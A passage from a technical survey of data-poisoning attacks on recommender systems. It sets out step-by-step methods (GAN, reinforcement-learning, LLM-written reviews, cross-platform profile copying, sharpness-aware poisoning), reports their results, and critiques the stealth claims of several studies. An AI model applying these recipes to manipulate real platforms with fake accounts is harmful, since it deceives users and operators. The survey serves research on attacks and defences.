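$$L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_u\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u}(\hat y_{ui}-\hat y_{ut})^2$$

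where Γ_u is user u's current list and t the target. The loss is lowest when the target scores the same as the listed items, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing them further down.

Zhao and colleagues' claim that this promotes the target and the user's favourites simultaneously is only partly true. If a listed item scores 0.9 and the target 0.1, the squared difference pushes the target's score up and the listed item's score down equally hard. The ordinary recommendation loss, which DDSP minimizes at the same time, protects the listed item. A small contrastive term also draws the target's embedding towards the listed items and away from all others.

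DDSP alternates between training this surrogate and generating fake histories from its recommendations. Because the surrogate now favours the target, the histories could easily fill up with it. DDSP therefore scores each candidate history by

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{|s|}\sum_{i\in s}\hat y_i+\lambda\,D(s)$$

where s is the history and D(s) the average distance between the embeddings of its items. The first term favours items the surrogate would recommend, and the second favours variety. The generator also never picks the same item twice. A wider mix of items connects the target to more kinds of history, and beam search, which keeps several promising partial histories at each step, usually improves the result.

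CL4SRec is a sequential model that uses contrastive learning, and SSL-attack is an earlier attack that generates fake sequences with a neural network. With 1% fake users and one unpopular target, HR@10 in percent was as follows.

| Victim and data | None | Popular fillers | CLeaR | SSL-attack | DDSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, Beauty | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.51 | 2.45 | 4.29 |
| SASRec, Sports | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.98 | 2.87 | 5.94 |
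| SASRec, Toys | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.26 | 4.30 | 4.66 |
| CL4SRec, Beauty | 0 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 2.67 | 3.17 |
| CL4SRec, Sports | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.85 | 3.27 | 4.07 |
| CL4SRec, Toys | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.97 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

On the Sports data, about 356 fake accounts led SASRec to recommend the target item to about 2,100 people, up from about 11. The attack's lead over SSL-attack was small on the Toys data, where SSL-attack did better against SASRec on lists of twenty, at 8.05% to 7.30%. The results are averages over five runs with a single target item, so they don't show how much the outcome depends on the item.

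Against SASRec, adding the variety term to the version without beam search raised the hit ratio from 3.34% to 4.04% on Beauty and from 4.61% to 5.46% on Sports, but made no real difference on Toys, the third dataset.

The evidence for DDSP's stealth is weaker. On the Beauty dataset, SASRec's ten-item lists included the item a genuine user chose next 7.70% of the time before the attack and 7.32% after DDSP. Random fillers lowered this rate to 7.30% and CLeaR to 7.27%, so an operator watching accuracy could hardly tell these attacks apart. DDSP's clearest advantage was against CL4SRec on Beauty, where SSL-attack halved accuracy to 3.72% and DDSP left it at 7.33%. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends promotion attacks to sequential recommenders that are language models.

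### Giving suspicious histories less weight

LoRec, the defence that Zhang, Sun and colleagues propose, uses a language model to judge whether a history looks genuine. The recommender keeps every account but gives suspicious ones less weight in training:

1. Llama 2, an openly available language model, receives the titles and categories of the items in a user's history and a request to assess how likely the user is to be a fraudster.
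2. A smaller network, the calibrator, reads the same history through the recommender's own embeddings and predictions.
3. The calibrator learns to separate known fake users from the accounts on the service, while keeping its summary of each user close to the language model's.
4. At regular intervals, users whose estimated probability of being fake is above the average lose weight and all others gain some.

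Repeating step 4 gives a wrongly suspected user the chance to recover. The language model is meant to help with unfamiliar attacks, because the known fake users in step 3 all came from the bandwagon attack.

For SASRec, LoRec changed the target items' HR@50, in percent, as follows:

| Data and attack | No defence | Language model alone | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, random | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
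| Games, bandwagon | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Games, poison model | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Games, unrolled training | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Arts, random | 5.65 | 1.34 | 0.58 |
| Arts, bandwagon | 4.08 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Arts, poison model | 1.98 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

With LoRec, the average target reached about 40 people instead of 550 under the random attack on Games. For GRU4Rec, the defence cut the poison model's hit ratio on Games from 1.14% to 0.14%. Recommendations stayed about as accurate. On a news dataset without fake users, the share of ten-item lists containing the article a person read next was 11.29% without LoRec and 11.33% with it.

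None of the four attacks in these tests accounted for the order of items. LOKI and the attack by Yue and colleagues already existed but were not included, and DDSP came later. DDSP's histories may be harder to recognize because a recommender could plausibly suggest their items one after another, whereas a random history can combine products that few people would buy together.

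## Attackers trained as generators or reinforcement learners

The attacks described so far search directly for the contents of each fake profile. An attacker can instead train a model to generate profiles. The model can learn from genuine accounts what a plausible history looks like, and once trained it generates each new profile in a single pass, whereas Huang and colleagues have to retrain their poison model for each fake user or small batch. The attacker also needs no gradients from the victim, because training adjusts only the attacker's own model.

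A generative model trained on genuine profiles learns to imitate them, but imitation alone doesn't promote the target item. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker when the target item gains exposure, which doesn't directly encourage profiles that look genuine.

### Generating profiles from noise

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposite goals. The generator produces artificial examples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is genuine. For fake profiles, the two networks compete over

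$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

where x is a genuine profile, z is the generator's input and D(·) is the discriminator's estimate. If the discriminator gives a genuine profile 0.9 and a fake one 0.2, the sum is −0.33. If the generator improves until its fake also gets 0.9, the sum falls to −2.41.

*Adversarial Attacks on an Oblivious Recommender* (Christakopoulou and Banerjee, 2019) applied this idea with DCGAN, a design originally meant for images. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second stage of the 2019 attack as zero-order optimization, which estimates a gradient from outcomes alone. For example, if raising a rating by 0.1 lowers the attacker's loss by 0.02, the estimated slope is −0.2. Each estimate requires another measurement of the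 recommender's response.

### AUSH: patching a genuine profile

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, start from real accounts instead of noise. For each target, their attack, AUSH, uses a few "selected items", which are the same in every fake profile. On MovieLens-100K these are three much-rated films from the target's own category. AUSH then builds each profile as follows:

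1. Pick a random genuine user with enough ratings as a template.
2. Copy a sample of that user's ratings as filler items.
3. Feed these ratings to the generator, which outputs ratings for the selected items.
4. Give the target the maximum rating.

Training combines the GAN objective with two further losses:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\sum_{j\in T}(\hat x_j-x_j)^2,\qquad L_{\text{shill}}=\sum_{j\in S}(Q-\hat x_j)^2$$

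Here x̂_j is the generated rating for selected item j, x_j is the template user's own rating, and Q is the highest possible rating. S contains the selected items. T contains the selected items that the template user has rated, plus a sample of the unrated ones, whose ratings count as zero. The reconstruction loss L_rec keeps the generated ratings consistent with the template user's taste. The shilling loss L_shill pushes them towards the maximum, so that the fake user resembles fans of the selected items. If the template user gave a selected film 2 stars, the two losses together push the generated rating towards 3.5.

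None of these losses includes the target item or a recommender, so AUSH never solves the bilevel problem. Its promotional effect comes from giving the target the top rating and placing the fake user near fans of similar items. Lin and colleagues point out that fixing the fillers at the minimum rating and the selected items at the maximum turns AUSH into the segment attack, an older heuristic aimed at fans of particular items.

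They added 50 fake users to each of three datasets. The victims were two factorization models, one of them neural, and two autoencoders, which reconstruct either a user's ratings or an item's. HR@10 in percent for random targets was as follows on two of the datasets, MovieLens-100K (ML) and Amazon Automotive (Auto):

| Attack | ML, factorization | ML, neural | ML, user autoencoder | ML, item autoencoder | Auto, factorization | Auto, neural | Auto, user autoencoder | Auto, item autoencoder |
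|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0 | 64.8 |
| Average | 17.9 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 0 | 65.0 |
| Bandwagon | 12.6 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0 | 93.1 |
| Segment | 3.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 21.7 | 97.8 |
| DCGAN | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AUSH | 18.5 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 89.7 |

AUSH did best on MovieLens, where the user autoencoder recommended a target item to about 190 people after its attack, compared with about 20 after the average attack. But it had the highest hit ratio in only four of the twelve combinations of victim and dataset, which also covered FilmTrust and Automotive. It never came first on Automotive, where profiles have only six ratings and the template therefore contributes little. Overall, AUSH was more consistent than any single heuristic, because the best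 heuristic changed from one victim to the next.

The DCGAN baseline had almost no effect, but it only generates fake-user profiles from noise. It omits the zero-order optimization that Christakopoulou and Banerjee use to refine the profiles, so the comparison doesn't test their whole attack.

The shilling loss was meant to make the attack strongest among fans of the selected items. On MovieLens, these fans saw the target more often than users overall when the victim was the plain factorization model (25.4% against 18.5%), but less often when it was the neural factorization model (11.7% against 17.0%).

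Lin and colleagues also tested variants of AUSH against the item autoencoder on MovieLens. Training without the discriminator raised the hit ratio from 16.8% to 18.5%. Favouring items with high average ratings when copying fillers from the template, instead of sampling at random, gave a hit ratio of 22.4%.

### PoisonRec: learning from exposure

AUSH gets no information about whether its profiles work. Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PoisonRec*, train an attacker on that information. They model the attack as a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which the current state contains everything relevant to the next one:

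- The state is the record of what the fake users have clicked so far.
- An action is the next item to click.
- The reward is how often the service shows the target item after retraining on the fake clicks.

The attacker trains a policy, a model that assigns a probability to each action. A standard way to improve a policy is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

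where π_φ(a_t|s_t) is the policy's probability of action a_t in state s_t, R is the reward and b is an average reward for comparison. Suppose the service shows the target 12 times after one trial attack and 4 times after another. With b = 8, the update makes the clicks of the more successful trial more likely and those of the other less likely. The recommender enters the formula only through R, so the attacker can treat it as a black box.

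The attack policy may have to choose among thousands of items at each step. Song and colleagues organize these items as the leaves of a "biased complete binary tree", and the policy reaches one by choosing left or right at each branch. For the 12,101 items in the Amazon Beauty catalogue used in the LOKI experiments, the policy would make 14 such choices instead of one choice among 12,101. The tree can also be arranged to favor the target items before training. If the targets have their own branch directly under the root, an untrained policy that chooses at random clicks a target about half the time, whereas without the tree it would click a given target about once in 12,000 attempts.

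Song and colleagues tested their attack against eight recommendation algorithms on four datasets and report that it performs well with very limited knowledge of the victim. However, the attack relies on feedback to make up for what it doesn't know, and the service has to retrain before each reward. If the attacker makes 100 policy updates with 10 trial attacks each, the service has to retrain 1,000 times, which would take almost three years with nightly retraining. Checking 50 accounts after each trial would also mean collecting 50,000 recommendation lists.

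These numbers are illustrative, but a single reward for hundreds of clicks gives the policy little information about which clicks helped. *Towards Robust Recommendation* lists low data efficiency and unstable learning as general weaknesses of attacks that use reinforcement learning. On a live service, fake clicks from earlier trials also stay in the training data and influence later trials, whereas an experimenter can restore the original data.

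Zhang and colleagues avoided these drawbacks by training LOKI's policy in a simulator. Gu and colleagues think attackers can rarely get periodic feedback from the real system. An attacker who can get feedback may collect it through "spy users", accounts that check which items the service recommends. CopyAttack, which reuses profiles from another platform, measures its rewards this way.

Attackers can also use reinforcement learning for goals other than promotion. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang and Ge (2026) train a reinforcement learner to generate fake interactions that make a recommender less fair.

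### RAGAN: adding written reviews

Some recommenders learn from the text of reviews as well as from ratings. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, present RAGAN, an attack that generates both. Their earlier attack, R-Trojan, wrote reviews with a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model whose text was often incoherent. RAGAN uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, a later Google model that also accepts images, and doesn't change the model's parameters. It works as follows:

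1. Select genuine users as templates. RAGAN favours users with long histories who have rated items similar to the target but not the target itself.
2. Reconstruct their ratings with an autoencoder, keep the items whose reconstructed ratings are closest to the originals, and give the target the maximum rating.
3. For each rated item, find three genuine reviews to use as examples. They have the same star rating, concern items with similar pictures, and describe the product in detail.
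4. Give the language model these examples with the item's name, picture, description and rating, and ask for a review in a randomly chosen style, such as that of an expert or a bargain hunter.
5. Train a surrogate recommender that reads reviews, and a detector called the guardian, on the genuine and fake data.
6. Adjust the profile generator to promote the target in the surrogate and to make the guardian classify the profiles as genuine, then repeat.

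With 3% fake users and access to all the data, HR@10 in percent was as follows on reviews of musical instruments and on a small sample from Yelp:

| Attack | Music, factorization | Music, NCF | Music, LightGCN | Yelp, factorization | Yelp, NCF | Yelp, LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| DCGAN | 36.0 | 18.1 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| AUSH | 37.8 | 20.7 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
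| Poison model | 43.8 | 25.3 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| R-Trojan | 55.3 | 33.8 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| RAGAN | 63.1 | 42.1 | 25.7 | 24.9 | 20.4 | 13.1 |

RAGAN led in every column. With half the interaction data, it still achieved 57.8% against the factorization model on the music data, more than R-Trojan achieved with all the interaction data. DCGAN came close to AUSH here, although it had barely any effect in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. The two studies used different datasets and victim models, but their results for DCGAN differ so much that it is risky to judge it from either study alone.

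Yang and colleagues attribute RAGAN's lead to better reviews. The reviews can't directly affect the results in this table, because none of the three victim models takes text as input. Yet removing the example reviews from the prompt lowered the hit ratio against the factorization model from 63.1% to 55.8%. The text must therefore affect which items and ratings the generator produces, presumably through feedback from the surrogate. How this happens is unclear, because the surrogate predicts from the reviews, and the attacker gets no gradients from the language model that writes them. The surrogate's feedback seems to matter, since removing it lowered the hit ratio to 46.7%.

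Review text can directly affect DeepCoNN, a recommender that takes reviews as input. With 0.5% fake users on the music data, or about seven accounts, RAGAN got the target recommended to 33% of users and R-Trojan to 12%. With eight accounts on Yelp, RAGAN got it recommended to 8.4% of users and R-Trojan to 5.5%.

### Simulating a customer without training data

Gu and colleagues also use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, but their attack, Agent4SR, requires no genuine ratings and no model training. The language model analyses the target's title and category and invents a person who would like it, including their age, occupation, interests and reviewing habits. It is then prompted to check whether this person would really want the target, and if not, it creates a new persona. Finally, it picks a varied set of personas from the candidates.

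Each simulated customer gives the target a top rating. It then sees batches of items from the service, chooses some that suit its persona, and rates and reviews them. To keep its behaviour consistent, the prompts include its most recent ratings and reviews, as well as past ones for similar items.

The reviews also describe other products as having features of the target. To promote a large display screen, for example, a fake user describes a game controller as a "peripheral device" and "deeply immersive". A recommender that learns from text may then associate people who like the controller with the screen.

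The victims were two factorization models, one of them neural, and two recommenders that use review text. With 5% fake users, Agent4SR had the highest HR@10 in ten of the twelve combinations of victim and dataset, but some leads were tiny. On Amazon book data with the plain factorization model, Agent4SR and the segment attack both reached 18.9% after rounding. Agent4SR's largest relative lead was on car products with the same model, where it reached 6.2% and the segment attack reached 3.2%.

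The effect on the review-reading models was much smaller. Agent4SR's best hit ratio on the book data was 1.1%, compared with 0.7% for the strongest heuristic with generated reviews. About 172 fake accounts therefore put the average target on roughly 39 people's lists, compared with 25 for the heuristic. Agent4SR's hit ratio fell to 0.7% without fake reviews and to 0.8% with random personas.

Seven RAGAN accounts thus achieved far more against DeepCoNN than 172 Agent4SR accounts did against these models. The studies used different datasets and victims, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that fluent reviews add little by themselves and that much of RAGAN's strength comes from genuine data and a surrogate. However, Agent4SR is easier to carry out, and it achieved its limited success against heuristics without either. Attacks on recommenders that are language models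 raise separate problems.

### Are generated profiles harder to detect?

In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish supervised filters, which learn from labelled fake users, from filters that use clustering or confidence scores. A supervised filter trained on older attacks may miss a new attack's fake users simply because its training data included none like them, and may catch them once the operator adds examples.

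Lin and colleagues claim that neither supervised nor unsupervised methods can detect AUSH, but they report results only for an unsupervised detector from 2015. That detector performed worst against AUSH and a version of it trained only to reconstruct ratings. The comparison shows that AUSH evades this detector better than heuristic profiles do, but not how well a detector trained on AUSH profiles would work. AUSH's own discriminator is a weak substitute for such a detector because it is a single layer that only adds up weighted ratings.

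They also measured how differently fake and genuine users rate each item, by averaging the differences in the shares of users who give it each star rating or no rating. AUSH's average difference was 0.012, compared with 0.055 for the average attack and 0.113 for DCGAN. On MovieLens, though, 90 of the 94 ratings in an AUSH profile are copied from a genuine account, so similar statistics are almost guaranteed. An operator could look for this copying by checking whether new accounts repeat dozens of an older account's ratings, but these tests don't include that check.

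Gu and colleagues tested Agent4SR against one supervised and one unsupervised detector, and both identified its fake users less reliably than those of the other attacks. In describing the test, they don't say which examples the supervised detector was trained on. They note that most existing detectors use only ratings, and they don't study how to detect machine-written text.

The evidence for RAGAN's stealth is the weakest of the three. Yang and colleagues argue that existing detectors are unsuitable because they focus on ratings, so they plot the guardian network's representations of the profiles instead. Fake and genuine profiles overlap in the plot, but the generator was trained to fool the guardian. They also measure perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well. RAGAN's reviews have lower perplexity than R-Trojan's, which they interpret as a sign of natural writing.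 But low perplexity is also a common sign of machine-written text, so an operator could use it to flag the reviews.

None of the three studies shows that its profiles would escape a detector retrained on them. Huang and colleagues did run that kind of test on their own attack, which lost more than half of its hit ratio. Feng, Yang and colleagues, in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, designed a detector for attacks that simulate genuine behaviour.

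Realistic fillers also don't hide the top rating that all the fake users give the target, even if each account looks ordinary on its own. In the AUSH experiments, the unpopular MovieLens films had at most one genuine rating each. After the attack, each had at least 50 ratings, nearly all of them five stars.

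## Attacks without access to the victim model

Companies rarely disclose their recommendation algorithms, but an outsider can learn about a recommender from the recommendations that nearly all sites display and the user ratings or reviews that some publish. A similar site is a third source, because its customers may behave in much the same way. Attacks built on these sources differ in how much data, how many accounts and how much time they need.

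### Learning item positions from displayed recommendations

In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) assume that the attacker knows only that the victim uses collaborative filtering. Like Yue and colleagues, who copied sequential recommenders from their outputs, they train a surrogate on collected recommendations. Their surrogate learns only which items the victim treats as close to one another and doesn't recommend anything to users.

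The attacker collects the recommendations in one of two ways. On a shopping site such as Amazon, each product page lists related items under a heading like "Customers who viewed this item also viewed". The attacker opens a random product page, records the list, moves to one of the listed items and repeats, favouring items near the top of each list. On a site that bases recommendations on each user's history, the attacker registers accounts, rates random items and records what each account sees.

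The surrogate gives every item a vector of 128 numbers. In slightly simplified notation, training minimizes

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\sum_{k}\hat r_i\Big(-\log\sigma(c_{ij}-c_{ik})+w_{ij}\Big[m+\log\frac{M}{q_{ij}}+d_{ij}^2-d_{ik}^2\Big]_+\Big)$$

Here i is the item that the attacker viewed or rated, j is an item on the resulting list, and k is an item not on it. The cosine similarity c and the distance d both measure how close two items are, and [x]₊ is the larger of x and zero. Both parts of the loss pull i towards j and away from k. The weight w_ij is larger when the surrogate still places j too far from i.

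The loss also uses q_ij, the rank of item j on the list. With M = 1,000 items, the logarithm adds 6.9 to the required margin for first place and 4.6 for tenth place. The factor r̂_i is the attacker's rating minus the midpoint of the scale. On MovieLens, where ratings run from 0.5 to 5, five stars count as 2.25 and one star as −1.75. A negative value reverses the objective, so training pushes an item the account rated below the midpoint away from the items the site then recommended.

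To check the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues trained five known recommenders on MovieLens-1M and compared item similarities. The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.68. On recommendations collected from live websites, the surrogate reproduced 74% of the ten-item lists on Amazon and 97% of those for Airbnb listings in Manhattan. The test items came from the collected data, so these figures partly measure how well the surrogate reproduces lists it was trained on.

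### Turning item positions into fake users

The attacker now works out where the items should be and which fake users might move them there:

1. Adjust the item vectors so that the targets become close neighbours of as many items as possible, while limiting the overall change.
2. Simulate a long random walk between neighbouring items, once with the original vectors and once with the adjusted ones, and count how often each pair of items occurs together.
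3. Subtract the first set of counts from the second to find the pairs that fake users should combine.
4. Give each fake user ten of these pairs and 30 popular filler items.

For example, if a tent and a target mug occur together 20 times in the first walk and 320 times in the second, the difference is 300, so many fake users will click both. On sites with ratings, fake users give both items in such a pair the top rating. To separate two items, they give one the top rating and the other the lowest. The attacker never retrains the surrogate on the fake data, so they can't confirm that these profiles would move the items as planned.

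Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks only on local datasets, for ethical reasons. They promoted ten items at once and measured the share of places on ten-item lists that these items filled, so their results aren't comparable with the hit ratios in other studies. The shares in percent, with fake users numbering 1% or 5% of genuine ones, were:

| Victim and data | Random, 1% | Reverse Attack, 1% | Random, 5% | Reverse Attack, 5% |
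|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item neighbourhood, MovieLens-20M | 2.33 | 11.72 | 8.77 | 38.52 |
| Pairwise factorization (BPR), MovieLens-100K | 0.97 | 4.53 | 3.94 | 29.76 |
| Neural collaborative filtering, MovieLens-1M | 0.63 | 1.24 | 3.72 | 30.01 |
| Denoising autoencoder, MovieLens-1M | 1.01 | 0.97 | 4.98 | 22.38 |
| Graph network, MovieLens-100K | 1.34 | 11.74 | 5.77 | 22.78 |

The attack worked well against every type of victim model with 5% fake users (about 302 accounts on MovieLens-1M). With 1% (about 60 accounts), it gained little or nothing against the two neural models on that dataset.

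*Reverse Attack* reports better results than heuristic white-box attacks, but its figures don't support the introduction's broader claim of outperforming white-box attacks in general. The gradient-ascent and Langevin attacks of Li and colleagues, which had access to the algorithm and all the data, usually did better across three factorization models and two datasets. Reverse Attack achieved 75% to 94% of the stronger of these two attacks' results with 5% fake accounts, but only 46% to 85% with 1%, so not knowing the victim model weakens the attack more when the attacker has few accounts.

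Collecting the recommendations also takes time and may take many accounts. The surrogates in these experiments learned from 100,000 recommendation lists per dataset. Zhang and colleagues limited themselves to four requests per minute on live sites, and at that rate collecting 100,000 lists would take 17 days. The lists came from accounts that rated random items. If each list requires a new account, the attacker needs 100,000 accounts to plan an attack that uses 47, and the reported attack sizes don't include those 100,000. Reusing accounts would reduce the number, and collecting recommendations by moving from one product page to another requires no accounts.

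The attacker can also focus on a small part of the catalogue. In the "Blues" subcategory of Amazon's digital music, which has 6,772 users, 100 fake accounts put target items in 43% of the recommendation-list places, while ten accounts put them in 6%. Zhang and colleagues found that about three quarters of Amazon's subcategories contain fewer than 10,000 items.

### Gaps and errors in public data

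An attacker who crawls published ratings can train an ordinary surrogate on them, but the crawl may miss some ratings and collect others that are wrong. In the one-factor example, a fake user raised the target's factor from 1.5 to 2.2. If the crawler had found only one of the three genuine users, the attacker would have expected a rise from 1.0 to 2.3, nearly twice the true effect. Errors in the filler items' ratings can weaken the attack more, because they can lead the attacker to choose fillers that place the fake user near the wrong people.

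*Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) addresses this situation with an attack known as RAPU. Xie and colleagues describe it as a gradient-based attack for incomplete training data, with a different loss from the unrolled attack by Tang and colleagues. They also compared the two attacks on MovieLens-1M with complete data. RAPU had a slightly higher hit ratio on a weighted factorization model (7.61% against 7.43%), the type to which both attacks had fitted their fake users, and a slightly lower one on BPR (3.07% against 3.33%). Preparing for missing data therefore seems to make the attack little or no less effective when the data is complete, but this comparison doesn't test how much RAPU helps when data is missing.

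Neither the poison model of Huang and colleagues nor gradient ascent was designed for incomplete data, but the poison model lost far less of its effect when only partial data was available. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) objects that even attacks designed for incomplete data require a lot of data, and calls existing methods "still far from practical".

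### Copying customers from another platform

Some platforms have overlapping catalogues. IMDb and Netflix share many films, and Amazon and eBay share millions of products. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents CopyAttack, which uses this overlap. The attacker copies real user profiles from a source platform to the victim's platform instead of generating fake ones. The attacker needs no genuine data from the victim but must be able to see its recommendations.

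The attack learns which profiles to copy through reinforcement learning:

1. Group the source profiles into a tree of equally large clusters, with similar users on nearby branches.
2. Choose a branch at each level, using a small policy network, until only one profile remains.
3. Use another policy network to decide what share of the profile to keep around the target item.
4. Register an account with the trimmed profile on the victim's platform.
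5. Check the recommendations shown to "pretend users", accounts that the attacker registered beforehand, and use the target's hit ratio among them as the reward.
6. Update both networks, and continue until the target is sufficiently visible or the profile budget runs out.

As in PoisonRec, the tree replaces one choice among thousands of options with a few choices, each among far fewer options. Trimming a profile reduces the number of clicks the attacker must make and removes items that may have little to do with the target. For instance, keeping a quarter of a 40-film profile leaves the target and the nine films watched closest to it.

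The pretend users may provide weak feedback. If 2% of genuine users see the target, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a random sample of 50 accounts does, and the attacker then gets no reward for a partly successful attack. Like PoisonRec, CopyAttack also needs many queries and has to wait for the victim's recommendations to reflect each new profile before it gets a reward.

CopyAttack requires the two platforms to have items in common, including the target item, so it doesn't suit a new product that no one has bought on either platform. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues object that an attacker can't count on the platforms having overlapping user profiles, but the method requires overlapping items instead, which is an easier condition to meet.

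Copied profiles come from real users, so their filler items should look natural. The victim's operator also can't find the originals among its own accounts, as it could with AUSH's copied ratings. But a copied profile can still stand out if tastes differ between the platforms or if the attacker copies many similar profiles.

Agate, Lo Re and colleagues (2025) make the latter criticism of CopyAttack in *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO*. Their attack edits the copied profiles and does most of its learning on a surrogate model. It begins with contrastive learning, which gives source users similar embeddings if they interacted with the same target item and dissimilar ones if they have no items in common. The attacker then clusters the users and keeps the cluster that contains those who interacted with the target, plus others with similar embeddings. The selection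 can therefore include useful profiles that don't contain the target.

A reinforcement learner picks profiles from this group and adds items, removes items or changes ratings. It trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose a successful edit had a probability of 0.10. With ε = 0.2, raising it to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further brings no additional benefit. This prevents one lucky trial from dominating the policy. The limit matters here because the reward, the change in the hit ratio, is often zero.

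The learner made 1.5 million changes to simulated recommenders that used a simple factorization model. A live service could hardly provide that much feedback. Agate and colleagues used MovieLens and Netflix data as the two platforms and kept only the films that appear in both. With 3% fake users, the attack on neural matrix factorization reached a hit ratio of about 25% on ten-item lists, compared with 9.5% for fake users with popular fillers and 2% for randomly chosen profiles. The attack also beat both baselines against BPR.

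These results support using a surrogate, but they don't show an improvement over CopyAttack, because Agate and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison. Agate and colleagues also leave tests of detectability to future work. Both victims rely at least partly on matrix factorization, like the surrogate, so calling the attack "model-agnostic" is a strong claim. The attack also needs some queries to the victim, because its last phase uses the victim's recommendations to refine the policy.

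### Why fake users overfit a surrogate

An attack optimized against one surrogate can exploit details that the victim doesn't share. For example, fake clicks may raise the target item's score only because of the exact positions of a few of the surrogate's embeddings. When the victim trains on the same clicks, its embeddings end up in different positions and much of the effect disappears.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, sharpness-aware poisoning (SharpAP), looks for fake users that still work after the surrogate's parameters change slightly. Suppose one set of fake users gives an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate, but the loss rises by 8 per unit that the parameters move in the worst direction. Another set gives 1.2 and rises by only 1 per unit. An ordinary attack would choose the first set because its initial loss is lower. But if the parameters move by 0.05 in the worst direction, the losses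 become 1.4 and 1.25, so the second set is the safer choice.

SharpAP therefore adds a third optimization to the bilevel problem:

$$\min_{\hat X}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X,\hat X,\theta)$$

The change δ turns the surrogate into an approximate worst-case victim, the nearby model on which the attack does worst. To find it, the attacker takes a step of length ε along the gradient of the attack loss. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and ε is 0.05, then δ is (0.03, 0.04) and the loss rises by about 0.25. The complete algorithm is:

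1. Train the surrogate on the genuine data and the current fake data.
2. Calculate δ and add it to the surrogate's parameters.
3. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the fake clicks at these shifted parameters.
4. Move the fake clicks along this gradient to reduce the loss.
5. Keep each fake user's N highest-valued items as clicks and set the rest to zero.
6. Return to step 1.

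Steps 3 to 5 can use the loss of an existing attack, so SharpAP can be added to other methods. Adding it to the unrolled attack increased the running time by about 4% on MovieLens-1M.

Xie and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the attack loss for any victim whose parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's. That assumption is doubtful for separately trained models. Flipping the sign of the first number in every user and item embedding leaves all dot products unchanged, but it moves a user at (−0.5, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.6), a distance of 1, while the experiments used ε = 0.05. Two models can therefore give identical recommendations even though their parameters are much further apart than the proof allows, so the case for SharpAP depends on its experimental results.

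### Results on five victims

The attacker in these experiments had all the genuine interactions but didn't know the victim model. The fake users numbered 1% of genuine ones, and the surrogate was the weighted factorization model. A hit meant that at least one of five target items appeared on a twenty-item list. "Unrolled" is the attack by Tang and colleagues. The hit ratios in percent were:

| Victim | MovieLens-1M, none | MovieLens-1M, unrolled | MovieLens-1M, with SharpAP | Gowalla, none | Gowalla, unrolled | Gowalla, with SharpAP |
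|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted factorization | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.83 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| BPR | 2.94 | 3.33 | 4.34 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.89 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 6.42 | 0.99 | 1.65 | 2.13 |
| SGL | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 0.97 | 1.61 | 1.93 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.34 | 1.10 | 1.44 | 1.62 |

SharpAP helped most on models that differ from the surrogate, as the theory of overfitting predicts. On MovieLens-1M, about 60 fake accounts reached 84 additional people through BPR with SharpAP, compared with 23 without it. On the surrogate's own type of model, the improvement was within the variation between runs. The 48% gain for BPR that Xie and colleagues highlight is relative to no attack, and the gain over the unrolled attack is 30%.

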